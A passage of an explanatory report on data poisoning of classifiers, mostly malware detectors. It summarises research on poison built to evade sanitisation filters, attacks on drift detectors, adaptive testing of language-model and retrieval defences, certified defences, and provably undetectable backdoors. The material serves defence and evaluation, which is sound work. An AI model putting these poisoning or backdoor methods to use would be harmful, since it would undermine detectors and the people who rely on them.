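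None of these datasets came from security, and nobody chose the errors to do the most damage. The results are still a good reason for the malware company to run its second series of flips, which is concentrated in the kinds of file the partner has mislabelled before.

### Poison designed around the filter

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed how much more damage poison can do when the attacker designs it with the defence in mind. The paper studied filters that remove suspicious records before training, a kind of acceptance gate. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean training data. The defender then removed the most unusual 5% of each class and used the rest to train a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs.

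The researchers tried five filters. Each one scored every record by a different measure:

- its distance from the average of its class
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages
- how badly a model trained on all the data fits it
- how far it departs from the main patterns of variation in the data
- its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour

None of the existing attacks tested could evade these filters. Two older methods, even with some improvements, raised a spam classifier's error to no more than about 10%. A tester who had used only those attacks would have had good reason to trust the filters.

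Koh and colleagues then designed three new attacks to get past all five filters. They ran each filter separately and credited an attack only with the damage it did against the filter that worked best. The strongest results with 3% poison were:

| Task | Error on clean data | Error after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Telling spam from legitimate email (Enron) | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| Telling good film reviews from bad (IMDB) | 11.9% | 29.2% |
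| Telling dogs from fish in photographs | 1.3% | about 8% |
| Telling a handwritten 1 from a 7 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

The attacker added about 124 messages to the 4,137 in the Enron training set. Mistakes on the 1,035 test messages rose from about 30 to about 245.

#### Why the filters missed it

The filters scored records one at a time, so poisoned records could evade them by being close to each other. One filter measured the distance from each record to its fifth-nearest neighbour. To use invented numbers, suppose most real messages are about 4 units from their fifth-nearest neighbour, and the filter removes anything beyond 9. It would remove a single strange message 20 units from everything else. But six nearly identical strange messages would each have five very close neighbours, so they would score close to zero, lower than most real messages, and the filter would keep them.

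The filter that measures how well a model fits each record has a similar weakness. Fitting one odd record barely reduces the model's total error, but the model will adjust to fit a whole cluster of them, and then they no longer look odd.

Filters based on class averages are harder to fool in this way, because 3% of the data can't move an average far. The attacker instead kept each poisoned record within the distance these filters permit. Each record changes the classifier very little, but the effects of 124 records pushing in the same direction add up. The filter still removes its 5% of each class, so if the poison has passed, it removes only genuine records.

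Grouping the poisoned records also did not reduce what the attacker could achieve. Koh and colleagues proved that, for common linear classifiers with two classes, copies of two poisoned records, one per class, can produce any change that a varied set can. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed and have a simple geometric shape.

Injecting random faults doesn't test for any of this. Faults drawn independently produce isolated errors, which these filters are good at finding, and the effects of those errors partly cancel out.

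Precautions against random errors can even backfire. Regularisation is a training setting that limits how strongly a model responds to any single record, and Jackson and colleagues recommend a moderate amount of it against random data-entry mistakes. In the Enron experiments, more regularisation generally increased the damage when the defender used the filter based on distance from the class average. It made the classifier less able to fit the real messages and the poison at the same time. (It could also help the filter based on model fit to catch more of the poison.)

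#### What the attacker had to know

The attacker in these experiments saw the clean training data and the test set, knew how the defender trained the classifier, and controlled both the content and the labels of the poison. Nobody looked at the messages, some of which might have seemed absurd to a human reader.

Koh and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions. When the defender used a different training method from the one the attacker expected, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the filter based on model fit prevented much of the damage. An attack that could only flip labels was far weaker, so someone who can write the poisoned files is a more serious threat to these filters than someone who can only mislabel existing ones.

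### What later work found

The differences between the four tasks came mostly from the data. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran several leading attacks on linear classifiers that had no filter. With 3% poison, the best attack added more than 30 percentage points of error on Enron, about 9 on the dogs and fish, and less than 4 on the handwritten 1s and 7s. On any one dataset, the attacks did about equally well.

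Suya and colleagues proved, for an idealised case, that a task resists poisoning when its classes are far apart, examples within each class are similar, and the attacker has little room for extreme records. This largely explains the differences they saw. It also implies that filters help somewhat, since they reduce that room. The five filters probably reduced the damage on Enron, where poisoning without a filter was even worse.

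Poisoning attacks also work on models more complex than linear classifiers. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced the attack that Δ-Influence later struggled to trace. It worked on deep neural networks trained from scratch and required changes to only 0.1% of the images in a large photograph collection. The attacker knew the network's design but not its random starting point. Getting one chosen image misclassified is a narrower goal than raising the error on all email, but it may be enough for a criminal with one piece of malware to deliver.

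Other work suggests that an attacker can succeed without knowing the defence. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) tested models that predict a number, such as a price. The attacker knew the training data and the model, assumed there was no defence, and made the poison inconspicuous. The same attack got past several existing defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an unprotected one.

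The closest evidence for malware comes from *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, the study of files that fool the antivirus engines used for labelling. Its attacker could submit files to the engines and see the labels but knew nothing about the detector, including its design and training data. When the poison for each target made up 0.06% of the training data, the detectors misclassified 92% of the targets on average. With the best of six defences in place, they still misclassified 82%. The average F1 score on ordinary files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points.

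### The rule that picks the training files

An attacker can also exploit how a pipeline chooses its training data. Some pipelines use a drift detector, a model that ranks new files by how much they differ from the training data. Analysts label the most unusual files, which then join the training set. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks on this process with Windows and Android programs.

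In most of the experiments, the drift detector picked 500 files, about 8% of the 6,212 in the month of Windows data. If a tester corrupted files at random before this step, more than nine in ten of the faults would never reach training, and analysts would correct many of the wrong labels among the rest. The trained detector would then look very tolerant, but an attacker can make files that the drift detector is likely to pick.

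The attacker in this study knew a tenth of the original training data. The poison consisted of harmless programs with a trigger added, which the analysts correctly labelled benign. Malware that later carried the trigger could escape detection only if the classifier classified it as benign and the drift detector ranked it outside the top 500, which an analyst would examine.

The classifier alone did little to stop the attack. On the Windows data, 100 poisoned files were enough for the strongest version of the attack to succeed every time. Results were mixed when the classifier was combined with the drift detector, and adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful.

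Yang and colleagues trace this to the type of drift detector that compresses each file into a short summary and can reconstruct the file from it. With many poisoned files in the training data, the model needed more room to separate them, so it moved files with the trigger away from ordinary benign programs. The files with the trigger then began to look unusual again.

A tester therefore can't find the worst case just by injecting as much poison as possible. An attacker with a copy of the system could try several amounts and use the one that works best. The experiments also favoured the attacker in one respect, because every file added to the training set at the update was poisoned. In a real month, the attacker's files would have to share the 500 places with genuine new software.

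### How realistic is the worst case?

Worst-case tests can exaggerate the danger, because real attackers often know and control less than the ones in research papers. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about who could access their data and models, then compared the answers with the assumptions behind six well-studied attacks, including poisoning and backdoors. Researchers often overestimated what attackers could do, particularly how much of the training data an outsider could alter. If outsiders can alter only 1% of a company's data, many published poisoning attacks won't work there.

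The same survey found that all six attacks were possible in some of the systems respondents described. It covered AI in industry generally rather than malware detectors, which depend on unusually open feeds.

The objection is stronger for control over data than for knowledge, because an owner can count and limit the files that each uploader or partner contributes. Koh and colleagues' 3% would be 15,000 files at the malware company. A partner that supplies 100,000 files could manage that, but an anonymous uploader probably couldn't without attracting attention. An anonymous uploader could more easily supply the 50 files of a single family unnoticed.

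An attacker's knowledge is much harder to limit. People leave companies and take what they know with them, products come with documentation, and an outsider can learn a lot by submitting files and watching the verdicts. The attacks that worked without knowledge of the defence are another reason not to depend on secrecy. Even the assumption that the attacker knows the test set can be realistic because, as Koh and colleagues point out, someone who wants particular items misclassified already knows those items.

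It therefore makes sense to assume the attacker knows a lot, but to base the attacker's assumed access on the pipeline's records. Tests with realistic access are also the best guide to what to fix first. If one attack needs 15,000 files from a trusted partner and another needs 50 files that anyone could supply, the owner should start with the second, even if the first does more damage.

### Designing an adaptive test

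Researchers who study evasion have long distrusted defences tested only against fixed attacks. According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), one study found that seven of the nine defences it examined from a single conference relied on hiding the signals that standard attacks follow, and a later study broke 13 more. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 defences for language models and got past most of them over 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

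An adaptive test needs an attacking team that did not build the defence. The builders tend to try attacks they have already thought of, and they have little reason to keep going once those fail.

The test plan should state what the team knows. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a filter for the documents that a language model looks up, distinguishes four levels:

- The attacker doesn't know that the defence exists.
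- The attacker knows how it works in general but not its settings.
- The attacker also knows which model the defence uses to compare documents.
- The attacker knows everything, including the thresholds.

*TRIS* tested only the first two levels and calls this gap the most important remaining limitation of its evaluation. Readers can therefore see exactly what the results cover, which they can't when a paper says only that a defence withstood "adaptive attacks".

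The plan should also set a budget, such as a maximum number of poisoned files, trial runs and hours of work. Without one, readers can't tell whether a team that found nothing spent two months looking or an afternoon.

Before attacking the defence, the team should show that its attacks work on an unprotected copy of the system. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about building rules, and first ran its adaptive attacks with the defence switched off. None did better than the ordinary attack. One couldn't produce any poison for 40 of the 72 test items, so its failures on those items would have looked like successes for any defence.

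A test also needs to let attackers respond to the defenders' final update. *CAITLYN* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write rules to detect malicious instructions. Attackers who could query the system rewrote their texts until 38 got through. After one update, the rules caught all 38. That is a useful measure of how fast the defence can respond, but it doesn't show how the updated rules would do against new texts written to evade them. The update also raised the false positive rate from 0.4% to 2.0%. In a system that checks 10,000 harmless texts a day, that would mean 200 false alarms instead of 40.

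Finally, the tester should confirm the worst result before reporting it. Suppose the team tries 40 equally harmful attacks and trains one detector for each. If recall varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.38 points, as in the malware company's earlier test, the worst of the 40 will look about 0.8 points worse than it is. Training several more detectors with new seeds for that attack removes most of this bias.

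#### The malware company's test

Suppose the malware company gives a separate team four weeks, 40 trial trainings and 500 files in the partner's feed, or 0.1% of the training data. The team's goal is to get one malware family past the detector. That family makes up 0.3% of the malware in the test set. The team works on an offline copy and may change its approach after each trial. When the four weeks are over, the company trains ten new detectors for each of the best attacks. The average results might be (again, the figures are invented):

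| Poison | Family missed, no acceptance gate | Family missed, full pipeline | Overall recall, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 95.0% |
| 500 random label flips | 6% | 5% | 95.0% |
| Published attack, unchanged | 88% | 9% | 95.0% |
| Adaptive attack, team knows the general design | 86% | 34% | 94.9% |
| Adaptive attack, team knows everything | 91% | 74% | 94.8% |

The result to report is 74%, along with the attacker's knowledge and budget. The gate stopped the published attack almost completely, so a test that ended with the third row would have made the pipeline look safe. Overall recall again hardly changes.

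The company should probably deal with the 34% attack first, because it needs only knowledge that an outsider could plausibly get. The difference between 34% and 74% shows how much of the gate's protection depends on keeping its details secret. After the company changes the gate, the team gets a new budget and attacks again, since the old results apply only to the previous version. The company should also check the false positive rate and the number of clean files lost at every round.

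If the team fails, the company has some evidence that the detector can withstand an attacker who adapts, but not proof, because a more skilled team, or the same team with another month, might have succeeded. The company could fairly report that three people who knew the whole pipeline and controlled 500 files tried for four weeks, and that their best attack made the detector miss 12% of the family instead of 5%.

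## What can be proved, and what can no test detect?

A certificate is a proof that no poisoning within stated limits can change a particular verdict, however skilled the attacker. An owner usually has to train the detector differently to get one.

### One file, one vote

The simplest certificates come from a vote. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into parts, train a separate model on each part and let the models vote on every new input. A hash function assigns each sample to a part using a number computed only from that sample, so adding a sample can't move any other. The new sample therefore affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

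Suppose *a* models vote for the winning label and *b* for the runner-up. At worst, each poisoned file takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up. After *r* poisoned files, the winner still has at least *a* − *r* votes and the runner-up has at most *b* + *r*. The verdict therefore stands if

*a* − *r* > *b* + *r*, which means *r* < (*a* − *b*)/2

If 100 models vote 80 to 20 that a file is malicious, 29 poisoned files can't change the verdict. With 30, the attacker might get a 50–50 tie. The owner can work this out from the vote count alone, without knowing whether the training data is clean. If the data already contains 29 poisoned files, the verdict would have been the same without them.

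A certified verdict can still be wrong. If all 100 models vote "benign" on a new kind of malware, the incorrect verdict gets a very strong certificate.

Altering an existing training file counts as two changes, since it amounts to removing one file and adding another, and the two may belong to different parts. The same goes for flipping a label, unless the hash ignores labels. Levine and Feizi also built a version for attackers who can only flip labels. Each model in it learns from all the samples but sees the labels in its own part only, which makes the models more accurate. At least half of the test images kept their correct verdicts against these amounts of poison:

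| Images | Training images added or removed | Labels flipped (second version) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | over 500 | over 600 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 9 | over 300 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

Nine images are less than 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The guarantee is so small because a larger one needs more models, which leaves less training data for each. The malware company in the earlier examples trains on 500,000 files, and its attacking team controlled 500 of them. To be certified against any 500 added files, a verdict would need to win by more than 1,000 votes. That takes at least 1,001 models, each trained on about 500 files, and with only 1,001 models the vote would have to be unanimous.

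If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, a partition vote whose models learn from as few examples as possible comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee any defence can achieve.

### Any amount of poison, if it is recent

A limit on the number of poisoned files is hard to assume for an open feed, because an attacker can keep uploading. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead assumes a limit on the attacker's time. In its method, temporal aggregation, the owner trains a new model each period, such as a month, and the last *k* models vote. In the simplest version, each model learns only from its own period's data.

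If the attack began within the last *t* months, it can have reached only the last *t* models, no matter how many files the attacker sent. (This is a limit on the attack's earliness.) At worst, all *t* of those models vote against the verdict. The verdict is therefore safe if, among the other *k* − *t* models,

votes for the verdict > votes for the other label + *t*

With 12 models and a limit of three months, the nine older models decide whether the verdict is certified:

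| Vote of the nine older models | Worst possible vote of all 12 | Certified? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 | 8 to 4 | Yes |
| 7 to 2 | 7 to 5 | Yes |
| 6 to 3 | 6 to 6 | Only if ties go to this verdict |
| 5 to 4 | 5 to 7 | No |

An attack on a 5–4 split would succeed only if the attacker turned all three recent models, which the proof can't rule out.

A second guarantee covers attacks that lasted no more than *t* periods, however long ago they happened. Such an attack affects at most *t* neighbouring models. In the recovery example, two weeks of poison affected 13 models in a row, because each model learned from 12 weeks of data. If 12 one-week models had voted instead, the poison would have affected only two of them at any time, so a verdict of 9 to 3 would have been safe throughout.

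The proofs assume that attackers can't forge arrival times. Attackers can choose when to send a file, and can block somebody else's clean file and send it later, but they can't make a file sent in June look as if it arrived in March. A pipeline's own record of when it first received a file meets this condition. The compile time stored inside a program doesn't, because the program's author can set it.

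Labels need dates too. Suppose a file arrives in March, and a false customer report changes its label in June. If the company then retrains its March model with the new label, the June attack affects the March model. An attack also continues after the attacker stops if the poisoned models' verdicts become labels for later files.

### What the vote costs when threats change

Wang and Feizi tested their method on 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost, published from February 2012 to December 2017. The task was to predict which of 41 sections a headline came from. They used the last 35 of the 71 months for testing and classified each month's headlines with models trained only on earlier months, as a live system would. They then calculated how many correct predictions an attack of a given length could not have changed, without running any attacks.

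With 24 monthly models, a sizable share of verdicts were safe from any attack that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Voting reduced accuracy only slightly on average, but accuracy was only 54% without it.

The average hides large differences between subjects. Before testing the vote, Wang and Feizi trained single models on either the latest month or the latest 12 months:

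| Section | Accuracy, latest month | Accuracy, latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| World news | 59.0% | 25.6% |
| Politics | 62.1% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 52.3% | 62.3% |
| College | 42.3% | 57.3% |
| All sections | 54.1% | 53.2% |

Older headlines helped with travel, which changes slowly, but greatly harmed results for world news. A vote of 12 monthly models depends even more on old data than a single model does, because 11 of the 12 were trained without data from the latest month.

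Malware probably resembles world news more than travel. If all the older models miss a new malware family and every model trained after it appears recognises it, a single detector retrained each month would catch it after one month. The vote of 12 would catch it only after seven months, when seven models recognised it, and would need ten months to certify the verdict against three months of poison. Weekly models would cut these delays to seven and ten weeks, but each would have less data, and the guarantee would cover three weeks of poison instead of three months.

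Some delay in catching new threats is unavoidable, because the vote resists any sudden change in the data, including one caused by a new threat. An owner could run an ordinary, quickly retrained detector alongside the vote and flag a file if either one flags it. The combined system would still catch any malware that the vote certifiably catches, even if someone poisoned the faster detector. The faster detector could still raise false alarms, so the certificate would cover missed attacks but not false alarms.

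### Certificates tested on malware

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) tested certificates on EMBER, a public collection with 600,000 training files described by 2,351 features each. The method trains 1,000 models, each on a small random sample of the data with some feature values randomly changed. In the malware test, each sample had 300 files. The models vote on each verdict, and a statistical calculation on the votes gives, with 99.9% confidence, the amount of poison that the verdict can withstand.

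In the following results, the attacker could change one feature in each poisoned training file, but could not alter the file to be classified:

| Training files poisoned | Test files classified correctly and certified |
|---|---|
| 0% | 79.2% |
| 0.07% | 75.9% |
| 0.13% | 69.3% |
| 0.20% | 57.4% |
| 0.27% | 0% |

At 0.20%, or 1,200 files, more than half of the test files still had a correct verdict that no such attack could change. The zero at 0.27% means that the method could no longer prove anything, but the detector might still have worked well. The main drawback, shown in the first row, is that the detector was right only 79.2% of the time even without poison. An ordinary neural network scored 98.4% on the same collection in the researchers' next study. *BagFlip* could certify almost nothing against backdoors on EMBER.

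That next study, *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023), was designed for backdoors. It starts with a partition vote, then checks for each model whether a small change to the file being classified could alter that model's verdict. If the check can't rule this out, the proof gives the vote to the attacker. With *N*₁ provably stable votes for the verdict, *N*₂ stable votes for the other label and *N*₃ unproven ones, the verdict stands if

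*N*₁ − *r* > *N*₂ + *N*₃ + *r*

The researchers planted a backdoor in 600 of EMBER's training files (0.1%), with a trigger of up to three features. They divided the data among 3,000 models, about 200 files each. Altering 600 files counts as 1,200 changes, so the system gave a verdict only when at least 2,700 models agreed and were provably stable.

| Defence | Malware with trigger: passed as benign | Malware with trigger: no verdict | Ordinary files: correct | Ordinary files: no verdict |
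|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | – | 98.4% | – |
| Filter for unusual training files (isolation forest) | 28.7% | – | 94.2% | – |
| Partition vote alone | 33.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% | 5.2% |
| Features divided among models | 0.7% | 65.0% | 76.4% | 23.4% |
| PECAN | 2.2% | 68.4% | 42.4% | 56.4% |

The fall from 67.2% to 2.2% is useful only if the pipeline has a separate way to handle files without a verdict. If it lets them through, 70.5% of the malware with the trigger gets past, slightly more than with no defence. If it blocks them, it also blocks more than half of all ordinary files. Zhang and colleagues suggest referring such files to people, which would be unworkable at half a million files a day. They also warn that attackers might deliberately try to cause abstentions.

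When the researchers made the system answer every time, 25.5% of the malware with the trigger got past it, and its accuracy on ordinary files was 89.2%. That is a useful defence, but most of its answers come without a proof.

The partition vote alone let through a third of the malware carrying the trigger. Its certificate is mathematically sound but covers only changes to the training data, and this attacker also changed the file being classified. Dividing the features among the models worked best here, because a three-feature trigger affects few of them. But that method's certificate doesn't cover wrong labels or added training files, which are the easiest poison to get into an open feed.

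More recent work looks for certificates that don't require a vote. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a method for unmodified training. The method is exact, meaning that it certifies a prediction if and only if no permitted poison can change it. Certificates based on votes are less precise, because a 5–4 vote may be safe even though its margin is too narrow to certify.

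Calculating a detector's exact tolerance to poisoned data is likely to take a lot of computation. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that finding the exact tolerance to flipped labels is NP-complete even for linear classifiers. No known method can solve every large instance quickly, so they calculate a lower and an upper limit instead. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers attackers who can change a small number of samples as much as they like. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) covers attackers who adjust their poisoned data as they watch a system learn, which is the harder case for detectors that learn from feedback.

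### A backdoor that no test can find

Certificates show that some attacks can't succeed, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can't be found. In their setting, a client pays a dishonest provider to train a classifier.

The first method uses digital signatures. Only the owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The provider adds a signature check to the classifier, which treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check and get the usual verdict. The provider can slightly alter any input so that it passes, and the classifier then gives whatever verdict the provider wants.

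A tester would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor by trying inputs. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The proof covers every efficient test, including those not yet invented.

A clean control doesn't help, because even a tester who can query both the original classifier and the altered one can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. Recall and the false positive rate will therefore match on any test set, and the tester can't measure the attack success rate unless they can make the trigger.

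Someone who reads the classifier's code might notice the signature check, but the second method hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the model's weights and its training data. The provider runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof that this backdoor is undetectable assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as do some of the newest encryption methods. It applies to simple networks with one hidden layer, where training leaves the random first layer unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive the further training that most networks go through. The second backdoor is also easier to copy than the first, because the provider makes the same change to every input, and anyone who sees one input before and after the change can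 reuse it.

Training the delivered model a little further may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same outputs but standard training no longer changes it.

#### How far the result reaches

All of this requires control over training or over the finished model, which someone who uploads files to a malware feed doesn't have. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable, because "spectral" methods can find the traces that poisoned samples leave inside a model. But on the EMBER backdoor, a spectral filter made no difference, and 67.1% of the malware with the trigger still got past the detector.

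Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a firmer reason why a data contributor can't do what a dishonest trainer can. A contributor who works through labels has to teach the model which inputs count as triggers by giving it examples. If the training program can learn that rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can learn it by running the same program. The contributor therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

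Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers. The first secret rule depended on a single position in the list. With 10,000 triggers, the attacked models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recognised it with 85% to 93%. The second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sets of models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

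The defender in this proof already has examples of triggers, which a security team may get only after an incident. The proof also concerns working out the trigger rule rather than noticing that a backdoor exists, and it doesn't cover poison whose content the attacker has optimised against a secret rule. An outsider's backdoor may therefore go unnoticed for years, but no known theorem guarantees that it is as safe from discovery as one planted by a dishonest trainer.

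The undetectability result matters most to owners who buy a trained detector, build on a downloaded model or pay someone else to do the training. They can't rule out a backdoor by testing the model's behaviour, however long they test. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring the provider to prove that it trained the model correctly, with honestly chosen random numbers. The malware company is much less exposed because it trains its own classifier and picks its own random seeds.

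### Testing what a proof assumes

A certificate holds only if the pipeline meets the conditions of the proof, and failure injection is a good way to check them:

| Condition | Fault to inject |
|---|---|
| Each training file affects only one model | Add one file, retrain every model and compare them with the originals |
| Nobody can backdate a file or label | Submit a file with a false date, and change the label on an old one |
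| An attacker can't exceed the certified number of files | Try to exceed it from one account, then from many |
| A trigger changes at most three features | Add a trigger to real programs and count the features that change |

The first check can be precise because the proof for the partition vote requires repeatable training, with fixed seeds and the samples in a fixed order. After the tester adds one file and retrains, every model except one should be bit-for-bit identical to its previous version. If more than one changes, something connects them, such as a pipeline that removes duplicates across the whole feed or an acceptance gate that compares files with one another.

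A shared threshold would be especially dangerous. In the experiment by Dolejš and colleagues, poisoned data may have raised the detector's threshold. If 100 models used one threshold tuned on the whole feed, a few poisoned files could shift all 100 votes and make the certificates worthless. A shared pretrained component creates a similar risk. Wang and Feizi's monthly models all used the same language model to read the headlines, so poison in that model would have reached every vote.

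The last condition in the table may be the hardest to meet with malware. Adding a single import to a program can change its size, its byte counts and several features that describe its imports. A trigger that looks tiny to a programmer may therefore fall outside a guarantee that covers changes to at most three features.

Failures are also easier to interpret here than in an ordinary injection test. If poison within the certified limits changes even one certified verdict, the pipeline has broken a condition of the certificate or the software has a bug, and the tester needs no confidence interval to tell. A probabilistic method such as *BagFlip* allows a small rate of exceptions.

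A certificate can also give a lower limit on worst-case recall, and an attack can give an upper limit. In an invented example, the malware company trains 101 models on separate partitions of its data and tests them on 1,000 malicious files with independent labels. The models' majority vote catches 910 of the files, 780 of them by a margin of more than 40 votes. Adding 20 training files can't change those 780 verdicts, whatever those files contain, so recall can't fall below 78%. An attacking team then designs and adds 20 files, which lower recall to 88%. The worst-case recall for 20 added files is therefore between 78% and 88%, and a better attack or a better proof could narrow that range.
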